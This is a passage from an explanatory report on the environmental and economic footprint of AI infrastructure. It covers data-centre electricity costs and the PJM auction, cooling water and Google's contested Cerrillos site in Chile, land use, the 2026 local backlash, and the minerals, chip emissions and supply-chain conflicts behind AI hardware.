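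Even if xAI lost in court, it might pay less than it would have lost by waiting for the grid. The penalty for one violation lasting a year would be at most 45 million dollars, and for 27 such violations it would be at most about 1.2 billion. Gaffney cites an estimate from Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data centre can earn 10 to 12 million dollars a year per megawatt. At that rate, if the first 27 turbines supported 300 megawatts, the data centre would earn at least 3 billion dollars a year. It is unclear how many violations a court would count, but these sums help explain why a company would install turbines first and argue about permits later.

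### When data centres raise other people's bills

xAI pays for the Southaven turbines itself, which keeps most of their cost off other customers' electricity bills. A data centre that uses the grid shares the cost of power lines and plants with everyone else, and this can push household bills either way.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of 1 billion dollars a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours a year, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If new data centres buy another terawatt-hour and the existing equipment can supply it, the charge falls to 9.1 cents. If the utility must spend another 200 million dollars a year on lines and plants, the charge rises to 10.9 cents. The IEA also distinguishes between grids with spare supply and grids where supply is tight. It says steady demand helps because it keeps expensive equipment in use, but data centres are so large and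 arrive so quickly that they are likely to trigger new investment.

The clearest American evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It includes the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Every plant in an area gets the same price, including those whose owners paid off the construction costs long ago, so a small shortage can greatly raise the total cost. In the auction for the year from June 2025, the price in most of the region rose from about 29 to 270 dollars per megawatt per day, and the total cost rose from 2.2 billion to 14.7 billion dollars.

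PJM's independent market monitor attributed 9.3 billion dollars of that total to existing and forecast data centres. That is about 140 dollars for each resident, though businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay a good part of it. In New Jersey, household bills rose by 17 to 20 per cent that June, largely because of the auction. Even without data centres, the auction would have cost about 5.4 billion dollars, more than twice the previous total, partly because old plants had closed and PJM had changed how it rates the reliability of the remaining ones.

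National evidence is more favourable to data centres. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in states where demand had grown most since 2019. Cheap power may have attracted the new customers, which would explain some of the pattern. The study's data also end in 2024, before the higher PJM prices took effect. A grid that had spare capacity in 2020 may have none left.

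Households may also pay more if forecasts of data centre demand are too high. The IEA notes that developers often request a larger connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers over several years. If a utility builds for 500 megawatts and the data centre draws only 300, the utility's other customers will probably pay for the unused 200 unless the developer's contract covers it.

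## Water, land and disputes over data-centre sites

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove the heat. The water comes from a particular aquifer, river or town supply, so the same number of litres can be trivial in one place and a serious loss in another.

### How cooling uses water

In a common cooling design, water collects heat inside the building and flows to a cooling tower, where fans blow air through the water. Part of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest returns to collect more. Evaporating a litre removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour its computers used.

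Minerals stay behind when water evaporates, so operators have to regularly drain and replace some of the water. Salty water corrodes machinery, which is why many companies use drinking water, according to WIRED (2025). Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly use treated municipal wastewater.

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a source. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. If a cooling tower takes in five litres from a river, evaporates four and drains one to a sewage works that discharges into the same river, it withdraws five litres and consumes four. The two differ far more at some power plants, which take in a large flow of river water, warm it and return nearly all of it.

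Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a data centre uses on site for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. A company that publishes its WUE should say whether it counts withdrawal or consumption. For the tower just described, the WUE based on withdrawal would be 25 per cent higher than the one based on consumption.

In closed-loop cooling, the same water circulates through sealed pipes. Chillers (which work like large refrigerators) and fans pass the heat to the outside air. The site uses almost no water once the pipes are full, but the chillers use more electricity. If removing the cooling towers raised the PUE of the hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of computing load from 1.2 to 1.3, the site would use another 70 gigawatt-hours a year. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, its annual emissions would rise by about 28,000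 tonnes, or 8 per cent.

Some cooling systems have a closed loop indoors and an evaporative tower outdoors, so a developer who promises "closed-loop cooling" may still need a lot of water. Special cooling liquids can save water and electricity, but WIRED reports that they may introduce "forever chemicals", which hardly break down in the environment.

Data centres with cooling towers tend to use the most water in summer, because hot weather increases the need for cooling. This is also when many towns have the least water to spare. Annual totals do not show this seasonal peak.

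### A data centre beside a town and a farm

The hypothetical site's computing equipment uses about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year. At a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, the site uses about 700 million litres of water a year, or 1.9 million litres a day.

The roughly 88,000 residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, used 5.1 billion litres of water in 2019, according to figures from the journalist Karen Hao (2025). That is about 159 litres per person per day, so the data centre would use as much water as 12,000 residents. Half a metre of irrigation water over a season, a plausible amount for a water-intensive crop in a dry climate, is 5 million litres per hectare, so the data centre's water would irrigate about 140 hectares.

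A WUE of 1 is probably higher than average, at least in the United States. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Water–Energy–Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure*, report that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023 and used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. The figures are from different years, but they suggest about a third of a litre per kilowatt-hour of total electricity.

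Generating electricity for data centres also uses water. Most coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, use it to cool the steam from their turbines, and water evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that this indirect use is 12 times American data centres' direct use, or roughly 4 litres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, the hypothetical site's power plants would use about 3.4 billion litres a year, nearly five times as much as the site itself. The figure could be far lower on a grid with more wind and solar farms, which need very little water.

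The indirect figure also weakens the case for closed-loop cooling. Generating the extra 70 gigawatt-hours would use about 280 million litres of water at power plants, offsetting 40 per cent of the water saved on site. Closed-loop cooling may still be worthwhile if the site is in a desert and the power plant is on a large river.

Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of AI and water, told WIRED that a data centre's footprint shouldn't include indirect water use, such as the water used to generate its electricity, because people rarely count it for other industries. He is right that it would be unfair to count indirect use for a data centre but not for a golf course when comparing the two. But an official planning for a new data centre and a new power plant in the same valley needs figures for both direct and indirect use.

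Researchers know little about how data centres affect nearby water supplies. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify thousands of studies. Of the 856 on water and data centres, about a quarter measured how much water the centres used, and only around 15 assessed the pressure on nearby supplies. The model may have misclassified some studies, but only very large errors would change this conclusion. Companies also withhold figures on their water use. In 2022, a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid disclosing how much water a Google data centre used, arguing that this was a trade secret. Google began to publish the figures after the lawsuit.

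### Google's plan for Cerrillos

In 2019 Google applied, through a subsidiary, to build a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos. The plan consisted of two computer halls with cooling towers, emergency generators and an underground power line, according to a ruling by the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that later heard the case. Three wells on the site would supply water to the cooling towers. To show that the aquifer could sustain this use, the company modelled the water level over 30 years with a maximum draw of 169 litres per second.

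Central Chile has had a severe drought since about 2010. The government restricted new rights to water from the aquifer in 2005 and stopped granting them altogether in November 2019. Google didn't need new rights because it had acquired existing ones and moved them to the site.

On 31 January 2020 Chile's national water agency wrote that Google's model predicted a 60-centimetre fall in nearby wells, and that it couldn't rule out significant harm. The environmental assessment service asked the agency to clarify, and a week later the agency reversed its position. Chileans have to pay a fee for water rights they leave unused. The agency had no record of such payments for Google's water rights, so it inferred that the previous owners had been pumping the water, in which case Google's wells would make no difference. It still described Google's information as deficient. On 24 February a regional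 commission approved the data centre and two other projects in a 50-minute session, according to La Tercera's *Google Chile*.

By then residents had started to organise. *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence* (Lehuedé, 2024) describes how MOSACAT (in English, the Socio-Environmental Community Movement for Water and Territory) formed in 2019. Most of its members were women, and none had technical training. They found the figure of 169 litres per second in Google's environmental report and raised it at street markets, assemblies and meetings with the company. Many younger people were proud that Google had chosen their district, but in a non-binding local vote, 49 per cent opposed the project and 38 per cent supported it.

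The municipality and a group of 14 residents challenged the permit in court. In February 2022 Google proposed to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled equipment, which would need no groundwater, and the assessment service decided that this change required no new assessment. The municipality and 13 of the residents then withdrew, leaving one resident to continue the case.

She won on the main point in February 2024. The court rejected the argument by Google's subsidiary that the complaint about water no longer mattered, saying that the assessment service's opinion on the new cooling system didn't change the permit, which still allowed the wells. It found that the water agency had contradicted itself and relied on guesses. Because the aquifer was in such poor condition, the court said, officials should have assessed it under the worst plausible circumstances, including climate change.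 The court annulled part of the permit and halted the project until the authorities had redone that part of the assessment. In September 2024 Google dropped the original design and announced that it would start again with air cooling.

Google's second attempt has gone much more smoothly. Until January 2026, a data centre in Chile needed an environmental assessment if it stored more than 80 tonnes of diesel for its generators or had a power line above 23 kilovolts. A decree by Gabriel Boric's government then raised the diesel limit to 1,000 tonnes and exempted power lines of up to two kilometres, as Roa Núñez (2026) reports in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*. Google revived the project that June, on the same land and with the same budget. In October the assessment service ruled that the project needed no assessment, according to BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve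 que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026).

MOSACAT and several other organisations have asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. They say the government tailored the decree to data centres. Their best evidence is that the decree raised the limits for storing fuel but not for producing or disposing of it, and data centres only store it. This is consistent with the accusation, but the government could have made much the same change to help every business with large fuel tanks.

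Air cooling should protect the aquifer from the wells, which was the campaign's main aim. But residents no longer have a public assessment in which to raise other concerns. In November, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026), MOSACAT told a regional council committee that the new design would bring noise and heat and could contaminate the aquifer with diesel. Air-cooled sites do need many fans, and a fuel leak above an aquifer is a hazard. An assessment would probably have examined how serious these problems would be in Cerrillos.

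### Lehuedé's elemental ethics

Lehuedé interviewed three MOSACAT members in 2022 and marched with the group. He also studied Indigenous communities that oppose lithium mining in the Atacama Desert. He uses both cases to develop an "elemental ethics", which starts from things people live with every day, such as water, instead of abstract principles such as privacy or fairness.

MOSACAT's members chose to campaign on water partly for tactical reasons. They knew of Chilean digital rights groups, but one member told Lehuedé that water "impresses people more quickly". People can more easily imagine their taps running dry than their data being misused.

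The activists also considered the plan unjust. One slogan was "this isn't a drought, this is a robbery", and a poster demanded that Google "free up the water". Lehuedé takes the poster to mean that water has claims of its own, beyond those of the people who own or drink it. The Indigenous Lickan Antay people in the Atacama consider water sacred, so a company can wrong them by taking it even if it pays a fair price and leaves enough to drink.

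Lehuedé uses the term "elemental ignorance" for the lack of basic facts about the water. MOSACAT asked for a study of how much groundwater the area had, but neither the municipality, its water company nor Google provided one. He suspects this ignorance is convenient for the industry. He also contrasts the activists' worries with the attention AI researchers give to human extinction, and asks whose survival counts in those debates.

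The argument about ignorance is the strongest part of the article. Two years after the interviews, the environmental court annulled part of the permit for a similar reason, because nobody had gathered enough information to rule out serious harm. The idea that water has claims of its own is harder to apply. It might rule out Google's wells, but it offers no obvious way to choose between a data centre, a vineyard and a swimming pool. The evidence from Cerrillos is also thin. Lehuedé acknowledges that AI wasn't central to the activists' thinking and that their neighbours may not share their views. Of those who voted, 38 per cent wanted the data centre.

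### A comparison that was wrong by a factor of 1,000

Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) made Cerrillos famous. It said that the data centre there could require more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population, when the two amounts are actually about the same.

According to Hao's correction, she had relied on a government document that gave the district's water use in litres, when the figures were actually in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). The blogger Andy Masley noticed that the result was implausible. Read as litres, the figures meant that each resident used 58 litres a year, or about 160 millilitres a day for all purposes. With the right units, the residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019. A flow of 169 litres per second is 5.33 billion litres a year, or 1.045 times as much.

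Masley thinks this is still much too high, and in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the data centre's likely use at 0.22 times the city's. The 169 litres per second was the most the company could draw, and few sites run at their maximum all year. Hao replies that there is no agreed way to estimate how far below the maximum an unbuilt data centre's use will be, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain.

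The physics supports Masley, because evaporating 169 litres every second would remove the heat from about 400 megawatts of computing, far more than 200 million dollars would normally build. Hao's new wording, that the site "could use" more water than the residents, accurately describes what the plan allowed, but readers will probably take it as a forecast. The 60-centimetre fall in nearby wells is more useful than any comparison with a town for judging whether the aquifer could spare the water, which neither ratio shows.

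A similar mistake had been circulating for years. A MOSACAT poster from 2020 claimed that the data centre would use the district's yearly water in a single day, and Lehuedé repeats the comparison. At 169 litres per second, the data centre would use 14.6 million litres a day, about as much as the district's residents. That would still roughly double demand on a shrinking aquifer, so the campaign didn't need the exaggeration. Hao also corrected a forecast that AI would "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The original estimate was for water withdrawn, much of which goes back to rivers.

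### How much land data centres use

A data centre with 100 megawatts of computing load might need 20 to 40 hectares for its halls, cooling equipment, substation and roads. The infrastructure that supplies it can take up much more. A 10-kilometre power line with a 50-metre-wide corridor crosses 50 hectares, although farmers can usually keep working underneath. Supplying the hypothetical site's 841,000 megawatt-hours a year from solar panels alone would take about 770 hectares, assuming each megawatt of panels needs two hectares and averages a quarter of its maximum output. The data centre's responsibility for that land, like the carbon savings from a power purchase agreement, depends on whether anyone would have built the solar farm without it.

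Data-centre sites themselves take up a tiny share of land in the United States. In *The AI water issue is fake* and later posts, Willison collects Masley's arguments. Masley argues that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024 and still grew more food than ever. He puts that area at 77 times all the land that data-centre properties will cover in 2028, which implies about 3,500 square kilometres for data centres, or 0.04 per cent of the country. His typical case is a farmer in Loudoun County, Virginia, who sells a mediocre hayfield for ten times its value as farmland.

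So data centres don't threaten the food supply, and some farmers profit greatly from them, but other people may not benefit. A tenant who rented the hayfield gets none of the money, and the neighbours see cooling fans where they used to see hay. Neighbours have more reason to object because data centres cluster. Developers want strong grid connections, fast fibre-optic cables, low taxes and often other data centres nearby, and only a few places offer all of these. Belaich (2026) reports in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* that Chile has 36 data centres operating and that companies plan another 34, mostly in the outlying districts of Santiago. The new exemption for short power lines gives developers another reason to build beside substations.

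Data-centre clusters compete with their neighbours for grid capacity as well as land. Marciniak (2026) reports in *The concentration of artificial intelligence in Big Tech* that a shortage of electrical capacity has delayed new housing in parts of London where data centres need the same grid connections.

They also form in dry places. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that two-thirds of data centres built since 2022 are in regions short of water. The low price of water helps explain this. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per cubic metre, the hypothetical site's 700 million litres would cost 1.4 million dollars a year, compared with 84 million for electricity. A developer who saves 2 per cent on electricity by moving to a desert saves more than the water bill. These figures support Koomey's argument that water prices and rules date from a time when water was less scarce.

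### The American backlash of 2026

In the United States, disputes over individual sites became a national movement in 2026. Voters in 13 states faced at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres that year, most of them on 3 November (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Of the 47 measures decided by 4 November, 46 went in favour of tighter control, either by imposing new restrictions or by rejecting proposals that would have encouraged construction. The votes took place where data centres were already controversial, so they don't measure national opinion, but 46 out of 47 is a remarkable result even for those places.

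New York had already gone further in the summer, when its governor, Kathy Hochul, began the first statewide moratorium, a year-long pause on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind. Other states hesitated to follow, but by August, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*, most states had at least one local government that had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures were temporary, to give officials time to write rules on matters such as noise, water and distance from homes.

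Some local governments paused data-centre development before anyone had proposed a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026*, a newsletter on political risks to the industry from Data Center Watch (2026), reports that Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a specific project. Boise, Idaho, approved a pause on "mega data centers" a week after the election, with no applications to consider. In Memphis, where xAI's gas turbines had made the subject familiar, an 18-month pause failed on a tied vote, and the council passed a 135-day pause instead.

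Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Arkansas and Idaho are conservative states, and Texas's Republican governor ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit of data-centre projects. WIRED suggests that people who never worried about the water used to make a burger or a T-shirt object to data centres partly because they doubt that AI's benefits justify its drawbacks. If that's right, developers who eliminate their water use will still face opposition.

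### The industry's case on water, jobs and taxes

The AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, calls data centres' water use "minimal and often recycled" and says it is less than that of America's golf courses. This is true for the country as a whole. The roughly 16,000 golf courses in the United States use about 6 billion litres a day, based on WIRED's lowest figure of 100,000 gallons a day per course. Data centres used about 0.2 billion litres a day on site in 2023, or about 2.4 billion if power plants are included. The larger figure is about 0.5 per cent of the country's total consumption of fresh water, which Masley puts at 132 billion gallons (about 500 billion litres) a day.

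National averages don't show the effect on local water supplies. Google's Iowa site, which used more water than any of its others, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024. That is as much as 64,000 residents of Cerrillos use, and more than any of the golf courses WIRED cited. Most of the company's sites used much less. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that data centres' water use isn't a national crisis but will be a big problem in places that are already short of water. Local suppliers don't always keep track of how much data centres use. One used 30 million gallons over several months before anyone noticed, according to Ars Technica's *Data center guzzled 30 million gallons of water* (2026).

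Developers also promise jobs. Construction can employ many people for a few years, but a finished data centre needs few staff. An advanced 100-megawatt AI data centre costs 4 to 5 billion dollars to build and equip. If it had 150 permanent employees, that would be around 30 million dollars of investment per job. A county that mainly wants jobs could probably find a better use for the land and the grid connection.

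The case on taxes is much stronger. A property tax of 1 per cent on the same site would raise 40 to 50 million dollars in the first year. In a county of 20,000 people, that is at least 2,000 dollars per resident, and the business itself adds no pupils to the local schools. The revenue would fall as the servers aged, unless the owner kept replacing them. It also depends on the county collecting the tax, and many states and counties offer exemptions to attract developers.

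On 23 November Baxtel, a data-centre directory, reported that commissioners in Lea County, New Mexico, had voted four to one to approve 130 billion dollars in industrial revenue bonds for a Google site, though the county doesn't lend Google this money. Under such deals, the county normally becomes the formal owner of the property, which lowers the company's property tax, and the two sides negotiate a smaller payment to replace the tax. The size of that payment largely determines whether residents gain. In many places, residents couldn't check such terms before a vote because developers had asked local officials to sign secrecy agreements. Some states have now restricted this practice.

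## Minerals, chips and electronic waste

Every server has an embodied footprint before anyone switches it on. This footprint is harder to measure than the server's electricity use because the materials pass through many companies and countries, where they mix with materials for cars, phones and buildings.

### From ore to a working server

An ordinary rack server weighs about 15.8 kilograms, of which 12.3 are iron and its alloys and about 1 is copper, according to figures collected by Schön and colleagues. AI servers are much heavier, and there is less published data on what they contain. According to Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap*, a single GPU, the most common type of AI accelerator, contains 20 or more minerals.

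Servers contain copper in their wiring, circuit boards and heat sinks. Mining it often exposes sulphide minerals to air and rain, which react with them to form sulphuric acid. The acid carries heavy metals into streams and soil. Some copper mines also concentrate naturally radioactive material in their waste.

The silicon in chips is made from quartz mined in many places. *Follow the Thing* (Valdivia, 2026) traces it to Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which has some of the world's largest deposits of very pure quartz, but most of that quartz goes into the crucibles in which factories melt silicon. Chipmakers would still struggle without those crucibles.

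Fewer countries refine minerals than mine them. Three countries produced over 90 per cent of the world's refined silicon, gallium and magnet rare earths in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). Data centres use gallium in power converters and rare-earth magnets in fan motors and hard drives. Rare-earth refineries, most of them in China, use large amounts of acid and can leave radioactive waste.

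Next, a factory grows the purified silicon into a crystal, slices it into thin wafers and builds circuits on them layer by layer. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists hydrofluoric acid and nitrogen trifluoride among the main hazards of this stage. Nitrogen trifluoride is a gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The factory also rinses the wafers with extremely pure water. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, reported using 260 million litres of water a day in 2022. That is about 18 times the maximum under Google's original plan for Cerrillos, though TSMC also makes chips for phones and many other products. During a severe drought in 2021, Taiwan's government gave chip factories priority over farms for water.

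Many workers in Taiwan's chip factories are migrants from Southeast Asia, and Valdivia cites research that describes long hours and exposure to toxic chemicals. She also cites a study of 16 Taiwanese electronics manufacturers, whose greenhouse gas emissions rose by 7.5 per cent a year between 2015 and 2020, or 44 per cent over the five years. This growth preceded the chatbot boom, so it is better evidence about electronics in general than about AI.

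Other factories then mount the chip on a circuit board with memory, a heat sink and capacitors. The capacitors, some of which contain tantalum, store a little electricity and release it when the chip suddenly needs more. Tin and gold connect the parts. The finished server runs for several years in a data centre before its owner resells, recycles or dumps it.

### How life-cycle assessment works

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from the extraction of its raw materials to its disposal. Researchers decide which stages to include, list the materials and emissions at each one, and convert them to a common unit, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. To work out how much of the embodied footprint belongs to a particular job, they usually divide it by time:

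job's share = embodied emissions × hours the job used the machine ÷ hours in the machine's life

Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, assessed five of Google's AI accelerators (TPUs). They work for Google and could use its unpublished manufacturing data. They estimated the TPU v5p's embodied emissions at 1,101 kilograms. The chip and its transport accounted for 585 kilograms, its share of the host computer for 299, and its share of the data-centre building for 218. They assumed a life of six years, or 52,560 hours, which gives about 21 grams of embodied emissions per hour of use.

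If a company trained a model on 1,000 of these chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, the run's share of the embodied emissions would be about 15 tonnes. Running the chips would add 158 tonnes by the location-based method, or 59 tonnes if Google's clean-energy purchases count. Embodied emissions would therefore be 9 per cent of the total by the first method and 20 per cent by the second. If Google retired the chips after three years instead of six, the same run's embodied share would double to 30 tonnes.

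Studies assume very different hardware lifetimes. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, assumes three years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) spreads the emissions of a French public supercomputer's processors over ten years. A public laboratory may well keep its machines that long, but a company competing to train the best model will probably replace them sooner.

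These studies also differ on which parts cause the most embodied emissions. In the French assessment, a server with four Nvidia H100 chips has embodied emissions of 2,056 kilograms, of which the host computer accounts for 1,400 and each chip for only 164. *EcoServe* (2025) also attributes more than half of AI servers' embodied carbon to the host. In Google's assessment, an accelerator's embodied emissions are about twice those of its share of the host. The studies differ in both hardware and methods, and the French study acknowledges that Nvidia's figure for the H100 covers only part of the chip's production.

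Carbon emissions are also a poor guide to metal use. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) finds that the processor and memory cause most of a graphics card's manufacturing emissions, while the heat sink and circuit board cause nearly all of its metal depletion (a measure that gives scarcer metals more weight). A smaller chip could therefore cut emissions but barely reduce metal depletion.

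One training run can use up very little metal. The ten runs behind the Tucano models accounted for 0.31 kilograms of copper. If the ore were 0.5 per cent copper, miners would have had to dig up about 61 kilograms of it, plus any waste rock. Larger models need much more hardware. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts the training of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 57 million GPU-hours, or the entire three-year lives of about 2,200 GPUs.

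### How much of each mineral goes to data centres

Data centres use cobalt and lithium mainly in backup batteries, and they need far fewer batteries than electric cars and power grids do. Even so, writers on AI's supply chains often name these two metals first. *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict*, a 2025 paper on global governance, calls Congolese cobalt essential for powering AI hardware.

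The IEA has estimated data centres' demand for some other minerals. The figures below compare the amounts needed for new capacity in 2030 with total world demand in 2024.

| Mineral | Main uses in data centres | Data-centre demand in 2030 as a share of world demand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Cables, circuit boards, cooling | Up to 2% |
| Silicon | Chips | Up to 2% |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard drives | Over 3% |
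| Gallium | Power converters, radio-frequency parts | Up to 11% |
| Cobalt and lithium | Backup batteries | No IEA estimate |
| Tantalum | Capacitors | No IEA estimate |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | No IEA estimate |

These percentages probably overstate data centres' share in 2030, because world demand will have grown by then. They also include data centres that do little AI work. AI therefore accounts for a small share of demand for copper and rare earths and a substantial share for gallium, but it isn't the main source of demand for any mineral in the estimate. The silicon figure covers all grades, including silicon for aluminium alloys, so chips' share of ultra-pure silicon must be much higher.

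A rough calculation suggests that backup batteries for data centres use a small share of the cobalt and lithium that goes into batteries. The world's data centres draw about 55 gigawatts on average. Ten minutes of backup for all of them would require about 9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, or 0.6 per cent of the 1,500 gigawatt-hours the world bought in 2025 alone. The share would be much larger if data centres installed enough batteries to run for several hours. Even then, many of the batteries would contain no cobalt, because manufacturers increasingly use lithium iron phosphate.

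The case is stronger for copper. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who studies technology, said in her 2025 speech *RARE/EARTH* that a large data centre needs over 1,000 tonnes of copper and that AI will require an extra million tonnes by 2030. The second figure may be too low, because the IEA expects data centres to need up to 512,000 tonnes in 2030 alone. But the energy sector accounted for about 75 per cent of the growth in demand for copper, battery materials and rare earths in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

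Data centres could still make copper harder for others to afford. The IEA expects mines to fall about 25 per cent short of demand in 2035. At an assumed price of 12,000 dollars a tonne, 1,000 tonnes of copper cost 12 million dollars, at most 0.3 per cent of the 4 to 5 billion dollars it takes to build and equip a 100-megawatt AI data centre. If the price doubled, it would barely affect the developer's budget, but it would noticeably raise costs for an electricity company trying to connect poor villages, because copper makes up 10 to 15 per cent of the price of power cables and transformers.

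Gallium has the largest data-centre share in the table, but extra demand for it may cause very little extra mining. Refiners recover it mainly as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, and companies don't open bauxite mines for their gallium. A higher price mostly encourages refineries to recover gallium they would otherwise throw away. The same is true of germanium, a by-product of zinc and coal.

### Coltan from Rubaya

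The Democratic Republic of Congo produces about three-quarters of the world's mined cobalt, but its coltan is more directly linked to AI chips. Coltan is an ore of tantalum, a metal used in some GPU capacitors.

At Rubaya, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, miners dig coltan, a tantalum ore, mostly by hand. UN officials have estimated that the area supplies more than 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. The armed group M23 captured it in April 2024. That December, a UN panel of experts reported that M23 was collecting at least 800,000 dollars a month in taxes on the coltan trade. The panel estimated that about 120 tonnes a month were going to Rwanda, where traders mixed the ore with Rwandan coltan. M23's tax therefore came to roughly 7 dollars a kilogram. The UN experts say that Rwanda's army supports M23, which Rwanda denies. In January 2026, part of the mine collapsed and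 killed more than 200 people, according to the province's rebel authorities.

It is very hard to tell whether tantalum from Rubaya ends up in AI hardware. Valdivia cites a 2022 report in which Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, named tantalum suppliers in Brazil, France, India, China and Japan. She says these companies extract the metal, but such reports generally list smelters, which may buy ore from elsewhere. Once traders mix ore from two countries, a smelter can't separate it. According to *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict*, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft concede that some of the smelters they depend on may handle ore from conflict areas. Tantalum also goes into phones, cars and aircraft engines, so AI companies share responsibility for Rubaya with many other buyers, and there is no good estimate of their part.

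### Valdivia's supply chains and Tubaro's dual footprint

Valdivia's chapter borrows its method from the geographer Ian Cook, who in 2004 traced papayas from a London supermarket back to a Jamaican farm to show buyers the people and places behind a product. Her earlier article, *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (2025), applies a similar approach to mining, electronics, data centres and electronic waste, with disputes over data centres in Mexico as its main case. She concludes that debates about algorithmic harm should cover the whole supply chain, because the communities it harms are often not the ones that use AI.

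Tracing the supply chain reveals harms that a carbon figure leaves out, such as the conflict over water between Taiwanese farmers and chip factories. But Valdivia traces GPUs as a type of product, using company reports and other people's research, rather than following individual GPUs. Her supply chain shows where the materials can come from, but not how much of the damage at each place is due to AI.

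Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, looks at minerals and labour together. A material footprint normally adds up all the materials extracted to make a product, wherever the extraction takes place. She extends the idea to "data work", such as labelling images or checking a chatbot's answers, and asks where the minerals and the labour come from. Because official statistics don't identify AI's purchases, she describes two cases instead of calculating a total.

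Argentina exports lithium to the United States, and some of its residents do data work for American platforms. Many of these workers are educated young men with regular jobs who want to earn dollars during an economic crisis. The platforms provide no social protection, so the workers rely on their other employers for it.

In Madagascar, a Japanese and South Korean venture mines nickel and cobalt at Ambatovy, while companies in the capital do data work for French clients. In 2021 mining provided 32 per cent of the country's exports but only about 1 per cent of government revenue. Most of the data workers are graduates under 35, and many live with their parents because the pay is low. Tubaro concludes that families and local employers subsidise AI companies in both countries, and that older economic inequalities are why the same countries supply minerals and cheap labour.

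Her argument about labour is convincing, because the workers' tasks are plainly for AI. Her argument about minerals is weaker, because Argentine lithium and Malagasy cobalt go mostly into batteries for uses other than AI, and she doesn't estimate AI's share. She also chose countries that export both minerals and data work, so the two cases can't show how common that combination is.

Tubaro repeats a 2022 finding that most emissions now come from making hardware and mining its materials. Google's assessment of its TPUs found instead that operating these AI accelerators caused most of their emissions under both accounting methods. Tubaro also cites an estimate that one year of a generative AI service requires as much metal and mineral extraction as making 5,659 smartphones. Almost all of that extraction was for users' devices and web servers, though most users would presumably have owned a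 phone or laptop anyway.

### Trade controls since 2023

Governments increasingly use their control of minerals as a bargaining tool. China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned most exports of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. In 2025 it added controls on several other metals used in electronics and, in April, on seven rare earths. The rare earth controls forced some carmakers to slow or stop production. An expansion in October would have covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology.

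China and the United States then reached a truce, and China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by about two months. The rare-earth suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The ban on the three metals is suspended until 27 January, but exports to American military users are still banned, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. The suspensions did not cover the April 2025 controls.

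The restrictions have split the market. By spring 2026, gallium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. A chipmaker can probably absorb the higher prices because it needs so little of either metal, but it can't make the parts that require them if its supplier can't get an export licence.

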